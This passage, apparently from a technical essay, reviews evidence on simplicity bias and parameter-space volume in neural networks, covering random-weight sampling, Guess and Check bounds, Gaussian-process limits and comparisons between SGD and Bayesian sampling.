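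y = v1 × max(0, u1x + b1) + v2 × max(0, u2x + b2).

The ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), is a common activation function, the nonlinear step in each hidden unit. Each unit has an incoming weight u, a bias b and an outgoing weight v, so a network with two hidden units has six parameters. If each parameter can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are 3^6 = 729 settings, but the network computes only 49 different functions on the inputs 0 to 15. Here are five of them.

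| Function on inputs 0–15 | Settings that compute it |
|---|---|
| y = 0 | 299 |
| y = x | 36 |
| y = x + 1 | 36 |
| y = 1 at input 0, and x at all other inputs | 4 |
| y = 2x | 1 |

Of the 36 settings for the line y = x, 34 use one unit to compute x and leave the other idle. A unit can be idle in 17 ways. If its outgoing weight is 0, its incoming weight and bias can take any value, which allows 9 combinations. In the other 8, the outgoing weight is −1 or 1, but the unit's output is 0 at every input, as when u = −1 and b = 0. Either unit can be the idle one, which gives 2 × 17 = 34 settings. The remaining two settings compute x + 1 with one unit and subtract 1 with the other. The function y = 2x has only one setting, because it requires a particular value for each of the six parameters.

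Idle units play the same role as unread bits on the 100-bit tape, except that an idle unit can take only 17 of its 27 settings. Adding a hidden unit can therefore reduce the line's share of the settings by a factor of up to 27/17, or 0.67 bits. Fixing all three parameters of the new unit would reduce the share by 4.75 bits.

Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their weights, doesn't change the function either. A network with two layers of 40 hidden units has (40!)², or about 7 × 10^95, ways to arrange them. Nearly every setting has this many rearrangements, whatever function it computes, so swapping doesn't favour the line over more complicated functions. Idle units do favour the line, because computing it leaves more units idle than computing a complicated function does.

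### Volume and precision

Real-valued weights add another redundancy. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weight and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged, because max(0, 10z) = 10 × max(0, z). The same is true for any positive number, so every working unit has infinitely many equivalent versions.

We then can't compare y = x with y = 2x by counting settings, since infinitely many settings produce each function. We can't compare volumes either, because the weights must satisfy exact equations, so the set of settings for each function has zero volume. We can instead accept any function within a stated distance of the line, as in the volume calculations for the model y = abx, or use a network that gives yes-or-no answers. A small change in that network's weights usually leaves all its answers the same, so the settings for a single function can have positive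 volume.

The volume still depends on the distribution of the weights. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, note that no uniform distribution exists over infinite sets such as the set of all weight settings, so researchers draw the weights from a normal distribution or uniformly from a limited range.

Computers store parameters with finite precision, so the possible settings of any real network can be counted. But counting each storable number once is very different from giving equal weight to intervals of equal length. In the common 32-bit format, there are as many numbers between 1/1024 and 1/512 as between 1 and 2, and about half of all the finite numbers lie between −1 and 1. A literal count therefore gives great weight to networks with many tiny parameters. Even with finite precision, someone still has to decide whether to count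 each stored number once.

### Boolean functions from random weights

Valle Pérez and his co-authors estimated P(f) for a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, and one yes-or-no output. They drew between 10^7 and 10^10 parameter settings from several normal and uniform distributions and recorded how often each function appeared. The seven inputs have 128 possible combinations of values, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and the network can compute almost all of them.

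If all the functions were equally probable, the chance of any function appearing twice in 10^10 draws would be less than 1 in 10^18. In fact, some functions appeared very often. Their frequencies closely followed a version of Zipf's law with no fitted constants,

P(r) = 1/(r × ln N),

where r is a function's rank by frequency and N is 2^128. According to this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1 per cent and the second most common has half that. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of this range is extrapolation, because a sample of 10^10 settings can't reveal how rare a function is once its probability falls far below 10^-10.

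To measure complexity, they wrote each function as a string of its 128 outputs and applied Lempel–Ziv compression, which divides a string into pieces that have not appeared earlier in it, so a repetitive string has few pieces and low complexity. All the high-probability functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. The results were similar when they measured complexity by the size of a Boolean formula for the function, or by how often changing one or two inputs changes the output.

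When a similar network was trained on target functions with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, its errors on the whole input space still tended to increase with the complexity of the target. The bias therefore isn't only towards functions whose outputs are nearly all 0 or nearly all 1, which also compress well.

### A bound on complex functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues expected this pattern because of a general bound that Kamaludin Dingle and two of them had derived for maps from inputs to outputs:

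P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

K(f) is a computable approximation to the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and a and b depend on the map but not on f. The bound is related to the coding theorem, but it applies to maps that a computer can always finish evaluating.

The map must be simple compared with a typical output. It must have many possible outputs, and many more inputs than outputs, so that output probabilities can vary. It must also be nonlinear, and it must not mainly produce pseudorandom outputs, such as the digits of π. A short program can generate these digits, but a compression method would assign them high complexity.

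The map meets the simplicity requirement in the limit of many inputs. With seven inputs, a typical function takes only 128 bits to write out, and a program that builds and evaluates the network would probably take more than that in most languages. The evidence for a simplicity bias in this small network therefore comes from the sampling rather than the bound.

The bound also doesn't prove that a map is biased. If no function had a complexity above 128, equal probabilities of 2^-128 would satisfy it with a = 1 and b = 0. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge this and say only that if a map is biased, the bias will follow the bound.

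The bound also allows simple functions to be rare. In the network with two hidden units, y = 2x is about as easy to describe as y = x + 1, but it has one setting instead of 36. A separate statistical result shows that a randomly drawn output usually has a probability close to the bound on a logarithmic scale. Simple functions with probabilities far below the bound can still exist, because random draws seldom produce them.

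### Larger initial weights

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied the strength of the simplicity bias without changing the network's size. They used the same 128 inputs and a network with ten layers of 40 hidden units, whose activation function was tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. They drew 10^8 parameter settings from normal distributions and raised the standard deviation of the weights, σ_w, from 1 to 8.

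The simplicity bias weakened as σ_w increased, but it barely changed in ReLU networks. The 2018 finding that the choice of weight distribution made little difference therefore holds for ReLU networks but not for networks in general.

With tanh and σ_w = 8, the network was still much more likely to produce a given simple function than a given complex one. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest had about 10^25 times the average probability of 2^-128. Yet most random draws produced complex functions, because there are so many more of them. The number of strings with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the total probability of all functions with complexity K stays constant as K increases only if P(f) falls as 2^-K.

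Suppose P(f) falls as 2^(−0.8K) instead. A function of complexity 20 is then 2^64 times as probable as one of complexity 100. But there are 2^80 times as many functions of complexity 100, so their total probability is 2^16 = 65,536 times that of the functions of complexity 20. The lookup tables on the tape gained total probability in the same way, because there were so many of them.

For σ_w = 1, the total probability was nearly the same at every level of complexity, so the bias roughly cancelled the growth in the number of functions. This network also did much better on simple targets after training than the one with σ_w = 8.

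### Other changes to the architecture

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, extended the comparison to more kinds of network. They drew random weights, evaluated each network on a grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the resulting pattern in three ways: the share of high-frequency waves in it, the order of the polynomials needed to approximate it, and its Lempel–Ziv complexity. The three measures were closely correlated.

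ReLU networks produced simple patterns at every depth and weight size tested. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activation functions, patterns became much more complex as the weights or the number of layers grew. Multiplying all the weights in a ReLU network by the same positive constant rescales its signals without changing which units are active, provided each layer's biases are scaled to match. In a tanh network, larger weights change the pattern because larger inputs push the units towards abrupt steps.

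Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept patterns simple with every activation function because signals could bypass the nonlinear steps. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within a layer to a fixed spread, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying signals together, as the attention layers of a transformer do, increased complexity. The number of units per layer had no effect.

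Teney and colleagues also built a network without the usual bias. It adds up sine waves of fixed frequencies, and random weights give every frequency equal strength on average, so its outputs look like white noise. Training can fit it to data, but they found it practically useless for generalisation. This finding helps interpret an experiment by Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues, who drew networks at random until they fitted the training data and found that these networks also did well on new data. Teney and colleagues reproduced the result with a different loss, but not with the sine-wave network. Random guessing therefore generalises only if the guesses come from a distribution that favours suitable functions.

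They found a similar bias in an untrained GPT-2, an early language model. They drew 1,000 sets of random weights and generated 100 tokens (short pieces of text) with each. The sequences were fairly repetitive, and more so with ReLU in place of the standard activation function. They always chose the most probable next token, which may account for some of the repetition.

A bias toward low complexity helps only when the target suits it. In one task, the correct label depended on the remainder after dividing a sum by 10, 7 or 4. A ReLU network could fit the training data in every version, but it generalised only when the divisor was 10, which made the labels change most slowly. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions after the researchers tuned the scale of the networks' signals.

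A remainder rule takes few words to write, so these ReLU networks favour only some of the functions that have short descriptions. The wrap-around in the sixteen-input example is also a remainder rule, with division by 8. With one hidden layer, the wrap-around needs three ReLU units and the line needs one. The line therefore ranks ahead of the wrap-around, as it did in the tape count, but the size of its lead would depend on the network.

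### Random networks that fit the data

The sampling experiments draw networks without using training data. Buzaglo and colleagues prove a result about the randomly drawn networks that fit the training data perfectly. They assume that a small "teacher" network gives the correct yes-or-no label for every case. The "student" network is wider but has the same number of layers, and each of its weights is drawn uniformly from Q values, including 0. The activation function must return 0 when its input is 0, and the training examples must be drawn independently from the same source.

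Let p be the probability that a random student computes exactly the teacher's function. Guess and Check, the procedure that draws students until one fits the data, would need about 1/p draws to find this function, and it stops earlier if another student fits first. It therefore chooses from a list of about 1/p functions, all drawn without regard to the training data. A function with a true risk of at least ε fits N independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is less than e^(−εN). The chance that any function on the list is bad and still fits the data is thus roughly e^(−εN)/p at most. The exact theorem requires

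N > (ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ))/ε,

and guarantees that the chosen student has a true risk below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

Surplus units keep p from being too small. Suppose there are 100 inputs and no biases, the teacher has 5 hidden units, and the student has 1,000. The student computes the teacher's function if 5 of its units copy the teacher's 500 incoming and 5 outgoing weights and the other 995 units have outgoing weights of 0. The 99,500 incoming weights of those 995 units can then take any value. Only 1,500 of the student's 101,000 weights must take particular values, so p is at least Q^-1,500.

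If Q is 16, about 42,000 examples guarantee an error below 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A standard bound that counts all the student's settings would require about 2.8 million. With 100,000 examples, the theorem also implies that students with errors of 10 per cent or more make up less than 1 in 10^400 of those that fit. This holds for all but an equally tiny fraction of possible training sets. Students like the poisoned networks of Huang and colleagues can still exist, but they are very rare among those that fit.

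The argument requires choosing at random among the students that fit. Looking for the single most probable setting would not help, because every setting has the same probability.

In deeper networks, the number of weights that must be fixed grows with the product of the student's and teacher's widths. Buzaglo and colleagues reduce this number by giving each hidden unit a scaling parameter. Setting this parameter to 0 switches the unit off, so its incoming weights can take any value. The number of parameters that must be fixed for surplus units then grows only in proportion to the student's width.

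With real-valued weights, the probability of copying the teacher exactly is zero. For networks with one hidden layer and no biases, they instead require the training data to lie at some minimum angle, or margin, from the boundaries where the teacher's units switch on or off. A student whose weights are close enough to the teacher's then gives the training data the same labels. This margin replaces the number of levels Q in the bound. But for normally distributed data, they found margins near the limit of numerical precision, so the bound was no better than for weights with finitely many values.

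The least certain assumption is that a suitable teacher exists. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they calculated that the theorem could account for the error of ResNet50, a standard network, if a teacher with about 159,000 parameters produced the labels. They could not check whether such a teacher exists. They also extended the theorem to teachers that make some mistakes, but the number of examples needed then grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

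*Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Berchenko, 2024) proves a similar theorem for random Boolean formulas, which combine inputs using AND and OR. If the shortest formula for a function of n inputs has L such operations, a large random formula computes it with probability at least ¼ × (8n)^-L. Guess and Check therefore finds a simple function before it has tried enough formulas for a bad one to fit by accident.

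For a million black-and-white images of 784 pixels each, Berchenko suggests that the target could need on the order of 350,000 operations, but this is only a rough estimate. If we require 90 per cent accuracy and put these numbers into the proof's inequality, the limit falls to about 12,000 operations. The theorem also concerns formulas rather than neural networks, so it is evidence that random construction can favour simple functions, but not that any particular network does.

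Pakman and colleagues provide newer evidence by counting networks directly. Every weight in their networks was −1 or 1, so their smallest model, with 75,958 parameters, had 2^75,958 settings. They explored these by flipping a few weights at a time and steering the search away from accuracy levels it had visited often. They could then work out how many settings each level contains from the amount of steering needed to visit all levels equally.

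Among parameter settings of this model that fitted every training image of handwritten digits, the most common test accuracy was 28.5 per cent with 30 training images, 66.6 per cent with 300 and 75.0 per cent with 600. Random guessing would give 10 per cent. Doubling the number of units in one layer raised the most common accuracy in five of six comparisons across two image collections, by at most 2.4 percentage points.

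These weights can't be 0, so Buzaglo and colleagues' construction for switching units off doesn't apply. A unit may still output 0 for every image, or two units may cancel each other. Random networks can therefore generalise well above chance without meeting the conditions of the theorem.

### Infinitely wide networks

In a network with one hidden layer, the output is a sum of contributions from the hidden units. If the weights are independent and the outgoing weights shrink suitably as units are added, the central limit theorem implies that the outputs at any finite set of inputs approach a joint normal distribution. The infinitely wide network is therefore a Gaussian process. Similar results hold for deeper networks. The correlations between outputs follow from the activation function, the number of layers and the variances of the weights and biases, whereas in the earlier examples of Gaussian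 processes someone had to choose them directly.

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, no biases and a single input x that is never negative, a hidden unit with input weight u outputs x × max(0, u). The network's output is a weighted sum of these terms, which is x times a constant, so every parameter setting gives a straight line through the origin, whatever the width. Biases allow the slope to change with x, but the network can still favour nearly straight functions.

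For example, suppose a ReLU network has n hidden units, standard normal incoming weights and biases, and outgoing weights with mean 0 and variance 1/n, and let n go to infinity. If the only observation is an output of 7 at input 7, the expected output at input 15 is about 14.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.8. From the same observation, the smooth Gaussian process in the section on functions gave an expected output of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 9.9. The ReLU network extends the line well because its random functions are usually nearly straight at inputs away from the origin. If the data came from the wrap-around, the network would make the same prediction with the same standard deviation, and the prediction would be wrong.

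Valle Pérez and colleagues checked how closely a finite network follows this limit. They drew 10^7 settings of a network with two layers of 784 units, and compared how it labelled ten images with samples from the corresponding Gaussian process. The frequencies agreed closely. They then used the approximation to estimate P(U), the probability that a random network gives the correct label to every image in a training set. For a function drawn at random from those that fit m independent examples, the expected true risk ε satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

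−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ))/(m − 1).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a network that gave every labelling equal probability would have P(U) = 2^-10,000, and the bound would be 50 per cent, the error rate of random guessing. If P(U) were 2^-1,000, the bound would be about 7 per cent.

For real images sorted into two classes, their bounds for a convolutional network (a type designed for images) were 13.4 per cent on MNIST and 48.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, the second of which is barely better than guessing. But P(U) fell by many orders of magnitude as they replaced more of the labels with random ones. Random networks are far more likely to produce the real labels than random labels, which they would have to memorise.

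Pakman and colleagues point out that results that assume infinite width do not directly apply to practical networks. Berchenko argues that narrow networks with many layers become simple for a different reason. In a ReLU network without biases, each layer has a small chance of outputting only zeros, and all later layers then output zeros too. With enough layers, the network almost certainly computes a constant.

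For a width of 2, each layer has at least a 1/16 chance of making the output constant, so fewer than 0.2 per cent of such networks avoid this over 100 layers. For a width of 40, the same argument gives a lower bound of only 2^-1,600, which is too small to matter in practice. A constant function is also useless for most tasks. Berchenko also proves, under strong assumptions about both the data and the solution, that deep networks that fit their data tend to copy the output of a similar training example. This rule is simple, but it would not extend a line beyond the training points.

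### Networks of a fixed size

Belrose objected to the universal prior on the grounds that a network's size is fixed, so training does not search over programs of different lengths. Every setting of the network with two hidden units does have six parameters, whether it computes y = 0 or y = 2x.

A simplicity bias can still arise when the size is fixed, as it did with the 100-bit tapes. The random ReLU networks were all the same size, yet they strongly favoured simple functions.

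The objection is stronger against treating a network's bias as the universal prior. A network can perform only a fixed number of steps, and random ReLU networks rarely compute rapidly changing functions, even those a short program could compute. Raising σ_w in a tanh network weakened the bias without changing the network's size. Hubinger's alternative, a prior over circuits with limited computation, is closer to these networks, but it would still have to reflect the activation function and the weight distribution.

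Recent work mostly supports the 2018 finding that a network's parameter settings are not spread evenly across functions. Pakman and colleagues regard the large volume of generalising solutions as a consequence of simplicity bias, not a separate explanation. P(f) depends only on the network and the distribution of its weights, but whether a solution generalises also depends on the true function. Sampling weights at random involves no training, so it cannot address the part of Belrose's objection about search.

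## Whether training follows the count

A correct count of parameter settings predicts how a trained network will behave only if training picks functions roughly in proportion to their volume. To state this exactly, let S be a training set and P(S) the probability that a randomly drawn setting fits it. For any function f that fits S, the probability of having drawn f, given that the drawn setting fits, is

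P_B(f | S) = P(f)/P(S).

The B stands for Bayesian, since this is Bayes' rule with P(f) as the prior. Let P_SGD(f | S) be the probability that SGD ends at f when it starts from random parameters.

The volume hypothesis concerns only P_B. Pakman and colleagues define it as the claim that, among settings with no training errors, those with low error on new cases take up a large volume. A counting argument also depends on P_SGD being close to P_B. Suppose most settings that fit the training data classify 75 per cent of new images correctly, while SGD reliably finds settings that classify 88 per cent correctly. The volume hypothesis is then more or less true, but the count is a poor guide to which settings SGD finds.

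The hypothesis would be false if randomly drawn networks that fit their training data did little better than guessing on new cases. If either randomly drawn or trained networks consistently did better on the same task, that would be evidence that P_SGD and P_B differ.

### Binary networks with up to 600 images

Pakman and his co-authors began with two results that seemed to conflict. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) drew networks at random until they fitted the data, and these networks did worse on new cases than those trained with SGD. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated volumes with a technique from molecular simulation, and found that on many tasks the typical network with a low training loss did at least as well as the networks SGD found. But Peleg and Hein mostly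 used 32 training images or fewer, while Yang and colleagues used far more data.

Pakman and colleagues covered the range in between with training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes, taken from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. They tested three networks with between 75,958 and 151,862 binary weights.

Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, estimates g(A, Q), the number of weight settings that get A training images and Q test images right. It starts with the same estimate for every pair (A, Q) and proposes flipping three to nine weights at a time. It accepts a change from (A, Q) to (A′, Q′) with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)). After each step, it multiplies the estimate for the current pair by a factor c, which makes it less likely to return to that pair. Once it has visited all pairs about equally often, it replaces c with its square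 root and starts a new round. When c is almost 1, the estimates barely change, and their ratios give the relative numbers of weight settings.

The slowest run took 645 hours. To keep the search manageable, Pakman and colleagues covered only a ten-percentage-point range of test accuracies, around a peak found in trial runs. They could therefore have missed a second peak outside that range.

They also trained the same networks by gradient descent, using either all the training images at each step (full-batch) or small batches (SGD). These are the test accuracies for the smallest network, in per cent. "Sampled" means the most common accuracy among settings that fit every training image.

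| Images | Training examples | Sampled | Full-batch training | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

Averaged over the three networks and both collections, full-batch training was more accurate than sampling by 26.8 percentage points with 30 images, 13.6 with 300 and 10.7 with 600. SGD's lead over sampling fell from about 23 points to 10 and then 8.5. All twelve gaps narrowed between 30 and 300 images, but four widened between 300 and 600. The trained networks' accuracy often varied by several points from run to run, so some of the widening may be noise.

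Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that volume matters more as data increase, which would reconcile the two earlier results. How well their numbers support this depends partly on how one measures the gap between sampled and trained networks. With 30 images, sampling the smallest network on MNIST achieves 38 per cent of full-batch training's improvement over guessing, and with 600 images it achieves 83 per cent. But over the same range, the ratio of the sampled networks' errors to the trained networks' errors rises from 1.7 to 2.2. On Fashion-MNIST, this ratio falls.

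As the training set grows, the test accuracies of the settings that fit it also cluster more tightly around the most common value. A trained network that scores ten points above that value with 600 training images could therefore be as unusual as one that scores thirty points above it with 30.

The volume hypothesis does fairly well in this experiment, since the sampled networks reach 66 to 77 per cent accuracy with 600 training images, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. But trained networks score 5 to 14 points higher in every comparison at that size, so SGD is not simply sampling from the weight settings that fit the training data. Pakman and colleagues also caution that networks with binary weights differ from the usual kind.

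### Drawing networks until one fits

Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis and supported it with Guess and Check. They reported that sampled and trained networks with similar losses had similar test accuracy, and concluded that the optimiser was of secondary importance. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and traced much of this similarity to how the trained networks were initialised.

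One of their tasks was to tell the digit 0 from the digit 7 after seeing eight examples of each. They used LeNet, a small image network with 43,746 parameters in its standard form. With each method, they collected 2,000 networks that fitted all sixteen images. The sampled networks averaged 82.8 per cent accuracy on 2,008 test images. SGD averaged 83.6 per cent with Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and 96.3 per cent with smaller starting weights, a standard choice.

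Rescaling a layer's weights does not change which class a ReLU network picks, so the choice of scale made no difference to Guess and Check. It matters to SGD because large weights produce extreme outputs. Once a network with large weights classifies all the training images correctly, its loss and gradients are close to zero, so training nearly stops. With smaller weights, SGD keeps going and moves the boundary between the classes further from the training images.

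Peleg and Hein also started SGD from 500 networks that Guess and Check had found. These networks already made no training errors, but further training raised their average test accuracy from 82.5 to 95 per cent. They infer that functions that generalise well occupy only a small part of the parameter volume that fits the training data. That inference depends on what counts as generalising well, since the sampled networks already scored far above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

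Theory offers one reason to expect sampled networks to improve with more data. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extend the theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues to deep ReLU networks with real-valued weights, drawn uniformly from a bounded range. Suppose that a network of width w and depth d closely approximates the true function. A random network of width W and depth D that fits n examples then has, with high probability, an error rate of at most about

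w × d × W × D/n,

ignoring constants and logarithms. An error here is an output that misses the true value by more than a fixed tolerance. If w = 5, d = 2, W = 100 and D = 3, the product is 3,000. The theorem then guarantees nothing with sixteen examples and becomes informative only with many thousands. Madhow and Wang chose random sampling because it has no preference for simple solutions beyond what the architecture supplies, and their theorem does not cover SGD.

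### Comparing individual functions

Two methods can have the same average accuracy and still return different functions, so Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared P_SGD and P_B one function at a time in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). Their main network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units, or about 1.9 million parameters, and learned to separate even from odd digits using 10,000 MNIST images. They trained it a million times from different starting points and ended each run as soon as the network fitted the training set. They defined its function as the labels it then gave to 100 test images, which made 2^100 functions possible.

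Guess and Check would never fit 10,000 images in practice, so Mingard and colleagues drew a million samples from the Gaussian process that the network approaches at infinite width, conditioned on the training data. These samples averaged 98.4 per cent test accuracy, and SGD averaged 98.1 per cent. The same few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of the probability under both methods, and the two probabilities for each function typically agreed to within a factor of ten.

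The agreement also held for other networks and data. On ionosphere measurements with 301 training examples, a network with three layers of 256 units averaged 95.4 per cent after training, against 94.6 per cent for the Gaussian process.

Mingard and colleagues explain the match by the enormous differences in volume between functions. The starting points from which SGD reaches a function f make up f's basin of attraction. The details of training may keep the size of this basin from being proportional to f's volume, but if one function has many orders of magnitude more volume than another, it will probably still have the larger basin.

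The number 2^100 makes the agreement look more surprising than it is. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were roughly independent, so the probability of a function is close to the product of 100 probabilities, one for each image. Both methods got fewer than two images wrong on average. The two methods may agree mainly because the same few digits are hard for both.

Still, the comparison shows differences that average accuracy does not. Mingard and colleagues also sampled from the neural tangent kernel, which approximates gradient descent for infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps. Its average accuracy was 98.3 per cent, between the other two. But about a third of the SGD runs produced functions that never appeared in ten million samples from the kernel.

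The match between SGD and the Gaussian process was much weaker when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20 per cent of the training labels. Average test accuracy was 94.2 per cent for the Gaussian process and 86.6 per cent for the trained networks. Functions that both methods found made up 99.3 per cent of the Gaussian process samples and 24.3 per cent of the trained networks. This fits the basin explanation, because functions differ less in volume when the labels are noisy, so other influences on training matter more.

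Mingard and colleagues also mention a less favourable result from 2020. Wenzel and colleagues approximated finite-width Bayesian networks by Monte Carlo sampling, which draws parameter settings in a long random walk, and found larger differences from SGD than earlier studies had found with Gaussian processes. Both methods are approximations, so the disagreement alone doesn't establish which is closer to P_B. But it does mean the close match at infinite width may not hold for the networks people use.

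### Effects of the optimiser

P_B depends on the network, the distribution of its weights and the data. It does not depend on the learning rate (the size of the training steps) or the batch size, so a count cannot explain differences caused by changing either one. In Mingard and colleagues' digit task, the optimiser Adam, a variant of SGD, had an average test error of 1.1 per cent with batches of 32 images and 2.7 per cent with batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate reduced the error for the larger batches to 2.1 per cent. With squared-error loss instead, larger batches did better than small ones.

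Mingard and colleagues regard such effects as second-order. They think volume explains why networks generalise at all, while the optimiser's settings explain some of the remaining variation. This is plausible where error rates are 1 or 3 per cent and guessing would give 50, but less plausible for Peleg and Hein's sixteen images, where the sampled networks made more than four times as many errors as the trained ones.

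Full-batch training, which lacks the randomness of small batches, was more accurate than SGD in 16 of Pakman and colleagues' 18 comparisons. These results don't support the idea that this randomness explains SGD's advantage over sampling. The advantage must then come mostly from following the gradient, or from where training starts.

Gradient training can also generalise worse than the count suggests. On some small tasks, a network memorises its training data and begins to generalise only much later, a delay called grokking. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) compare this to a liquid that cools too quickly and hardens into glass. In their account, gradient methods lower the loss so fast that the network gets stuck in solutions that generalise poorly. They found that generalising solutions had an even greater advantage in volume on these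 tasks than on those Yang and colleagues studied. Their experimental optimiser, based on Wang–Landau sampling, removed the delay.

On these tasks the count favours generalisation, but a network trained in the ordinary way still memorises first, so the count is a poor guide to its behaviour early in training.

### Wider networks

The function count predicts that wider networks generalise worse, while the tape count predicts no change. Experiments that vary the width can test both predictions.

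Peleg and Hein varied LeNet's width, giving it between 269 and 43,746 parameters for MNIST and between 409 and 61,326 for CIFAR-10. Even the narrowest version could fit any labelling of the few training images. The accuracy of the sampled networks stayed about the same across widths, apart from a slight rise among the narrower versions on CIFAR-10. The chance that a random network would fit the data also stayed roughly constant, but the trained networks improved with width.

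Sampling thus behaved much as expected from the tape count, and the improvement came from SGD. In wider networks, SGD left more distance between the training images and the class boundary. The narrowest network also generalised well after training on 400 images, so it has good settings, but SGD failed to find them when there were few training images.

In Pakman and colleagues' experiment, doubling one layer's width helped sampled networks only slightly but raised trained networks' accuracy in all twelve comparisons, by 0.5 to 7.5 points. Yang and colleagues report in the version of their study published in 2026 that the typical network's advantage over SGD is larger in narrow networks. According to Pakman and colleagues, this advantage disappears in one of the examples once the network is wide enough. One would expect this if SGD benefits more from width than sampling does.

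Belrose and Pope claimed that wider networks never do worse, provided one scales the initial weights and step sizes to the width. Peleg and Hein met the first part of this condition by using the standard initialisation, which gives smaller weights to layers with more inputs. Their runs with weights between −1 and 1 show how much SGD's results can depend on such choices, even at a single width.

In other set-ups, widening a network can raise its test loss over some range of widths. Wilson shows an example of *double descent* in ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on the CIFAR-100 dataset. As the layers become wider, the test loss falls, rises, and then falls again. The second fall typically begins at about the size where a model can fit all its training data. A function count might be compatible with the rise, but it doesn't explain the second fall.

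The number of layers has less consistent effects. Peleg and Hein found that sampled networks always did worse with more layers, while trained networks did worse or stayed the same. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that Guess and Check generalises better with depth in matrix factorisation, a simplified setting in which the model is a product of matrices. Pakman and colleagues' results for depth were mixed. Adding parameters can therefore have very different effects on the volumes depending on where they are added.

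A participant in the 2024 exchange suggested that larger networks find simpler solutions because training has more algorithms to choose from. Wilson cites some evidence that larger networks are simpler after training. They can have fewer effective parameters than smaller networks and sometimes compress to a smaller size. Larger language models also generate less complex sequences. Wilson's tentative explanation is that the volume of flat, compressible solutions grows quickly with network size, but he calls the question open. Measurements on trained networks cannot separate the effect of volume from that of training, and in Peleg and Hein's experiments, increasing width helped only the trained networks.

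### Random labels

Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiment shows that networks can memorise, but not that they tend to. According to Mingard and colleagues, fitting the random labels took only moderately more computation than fitting the correct ones.

The experiment with random labels cannot show whether a learner prefers patterns or lookup tables, because every function that fits random labels has memorised them. Even a learner that strongly favours patterns would end up memorising. A preference can appear only when the data allow both kinds of solution. With correct labels, both are possible, as the poisoned networks confirm, but sampled and trained networks mostly find the pattern.

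When only some of the labels are random, a network has to memorise the wrong ones but can still follow the pattern everywhere else. With a fifth of the labels randomised, the networks in Mingard and colleagues' experiment fitted all the training data and still classified 86.6 per cent of new digits correctly. Other kinds of model can do this too. Wilson describes a Gaussian process that fits CIFAR-10 images perfectly with some of their labels altered, and its accuracy on new images declines steadily as more labels are altered.

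Madhow and Wang prove a related result for sampled networks. If someone changes m of the n training outputs by a bounded amount, the earlier bound on the error rate becomes roughly

W × (w × D + m) × d/n,

under a mild condition on how the inputs are distributed. For the proof, they take a small network that computes the true function and attach a part that memorises. This part adds a narrow spike at each altered point and leaves the output elsewhere almost unchanged. The combined network is still fairly small, so it has many equivalents among the larger networks. Madhow and Wang do not expect sampled networks to contain such a part. Their bound is also weak for wide networks. With a width of 100, it says nothing useful unless far fewer than 1 per cent of the outputs are wrong.

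Two networks that fit the same noise may differ in what else they retain. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) studied networks that had learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. After memorising additional, noisy data, networks sampled by volume kept a test accuracy of about 95 per cent on the original task, while networks trained with AdamW, a widely used optimiser, fell to about 75 per cent. Both groups had generalised well beforehand, so good test accuracy did not mean that training had found a typical solution.

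### From small experiments to large models

Direct sampling quickly becomes impossible as the training set grows. If a random network were equally likely to produce every possible labeling, Guess and Check would need about 65,000 draws to fit 16 images in two classes and 4.3 billion to fit 32. For 600 images in ten classes, it would need 10^600. Simplicity bias reduces these numbers when the labels follow a simple pattern, but not enough to make the method practical. The Wang–Landau algorithm gets further but is slow even for small binary networks.

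The Gaussian process can handle 10,000 examples, but the architecture determines its correlations before training begins. A finite network can develop new internal features as it learns, and this may be an important part of what large models do.

Large language models raise a further problem because they generally do not fit their training data perfectly. Wilson notes that many of them are also not overparameterised, meaning they don't have more parameters than training examples. Comparing volumes for such a model first requires deciding how low the loss must be for a parameter setting to count as fitting the data.

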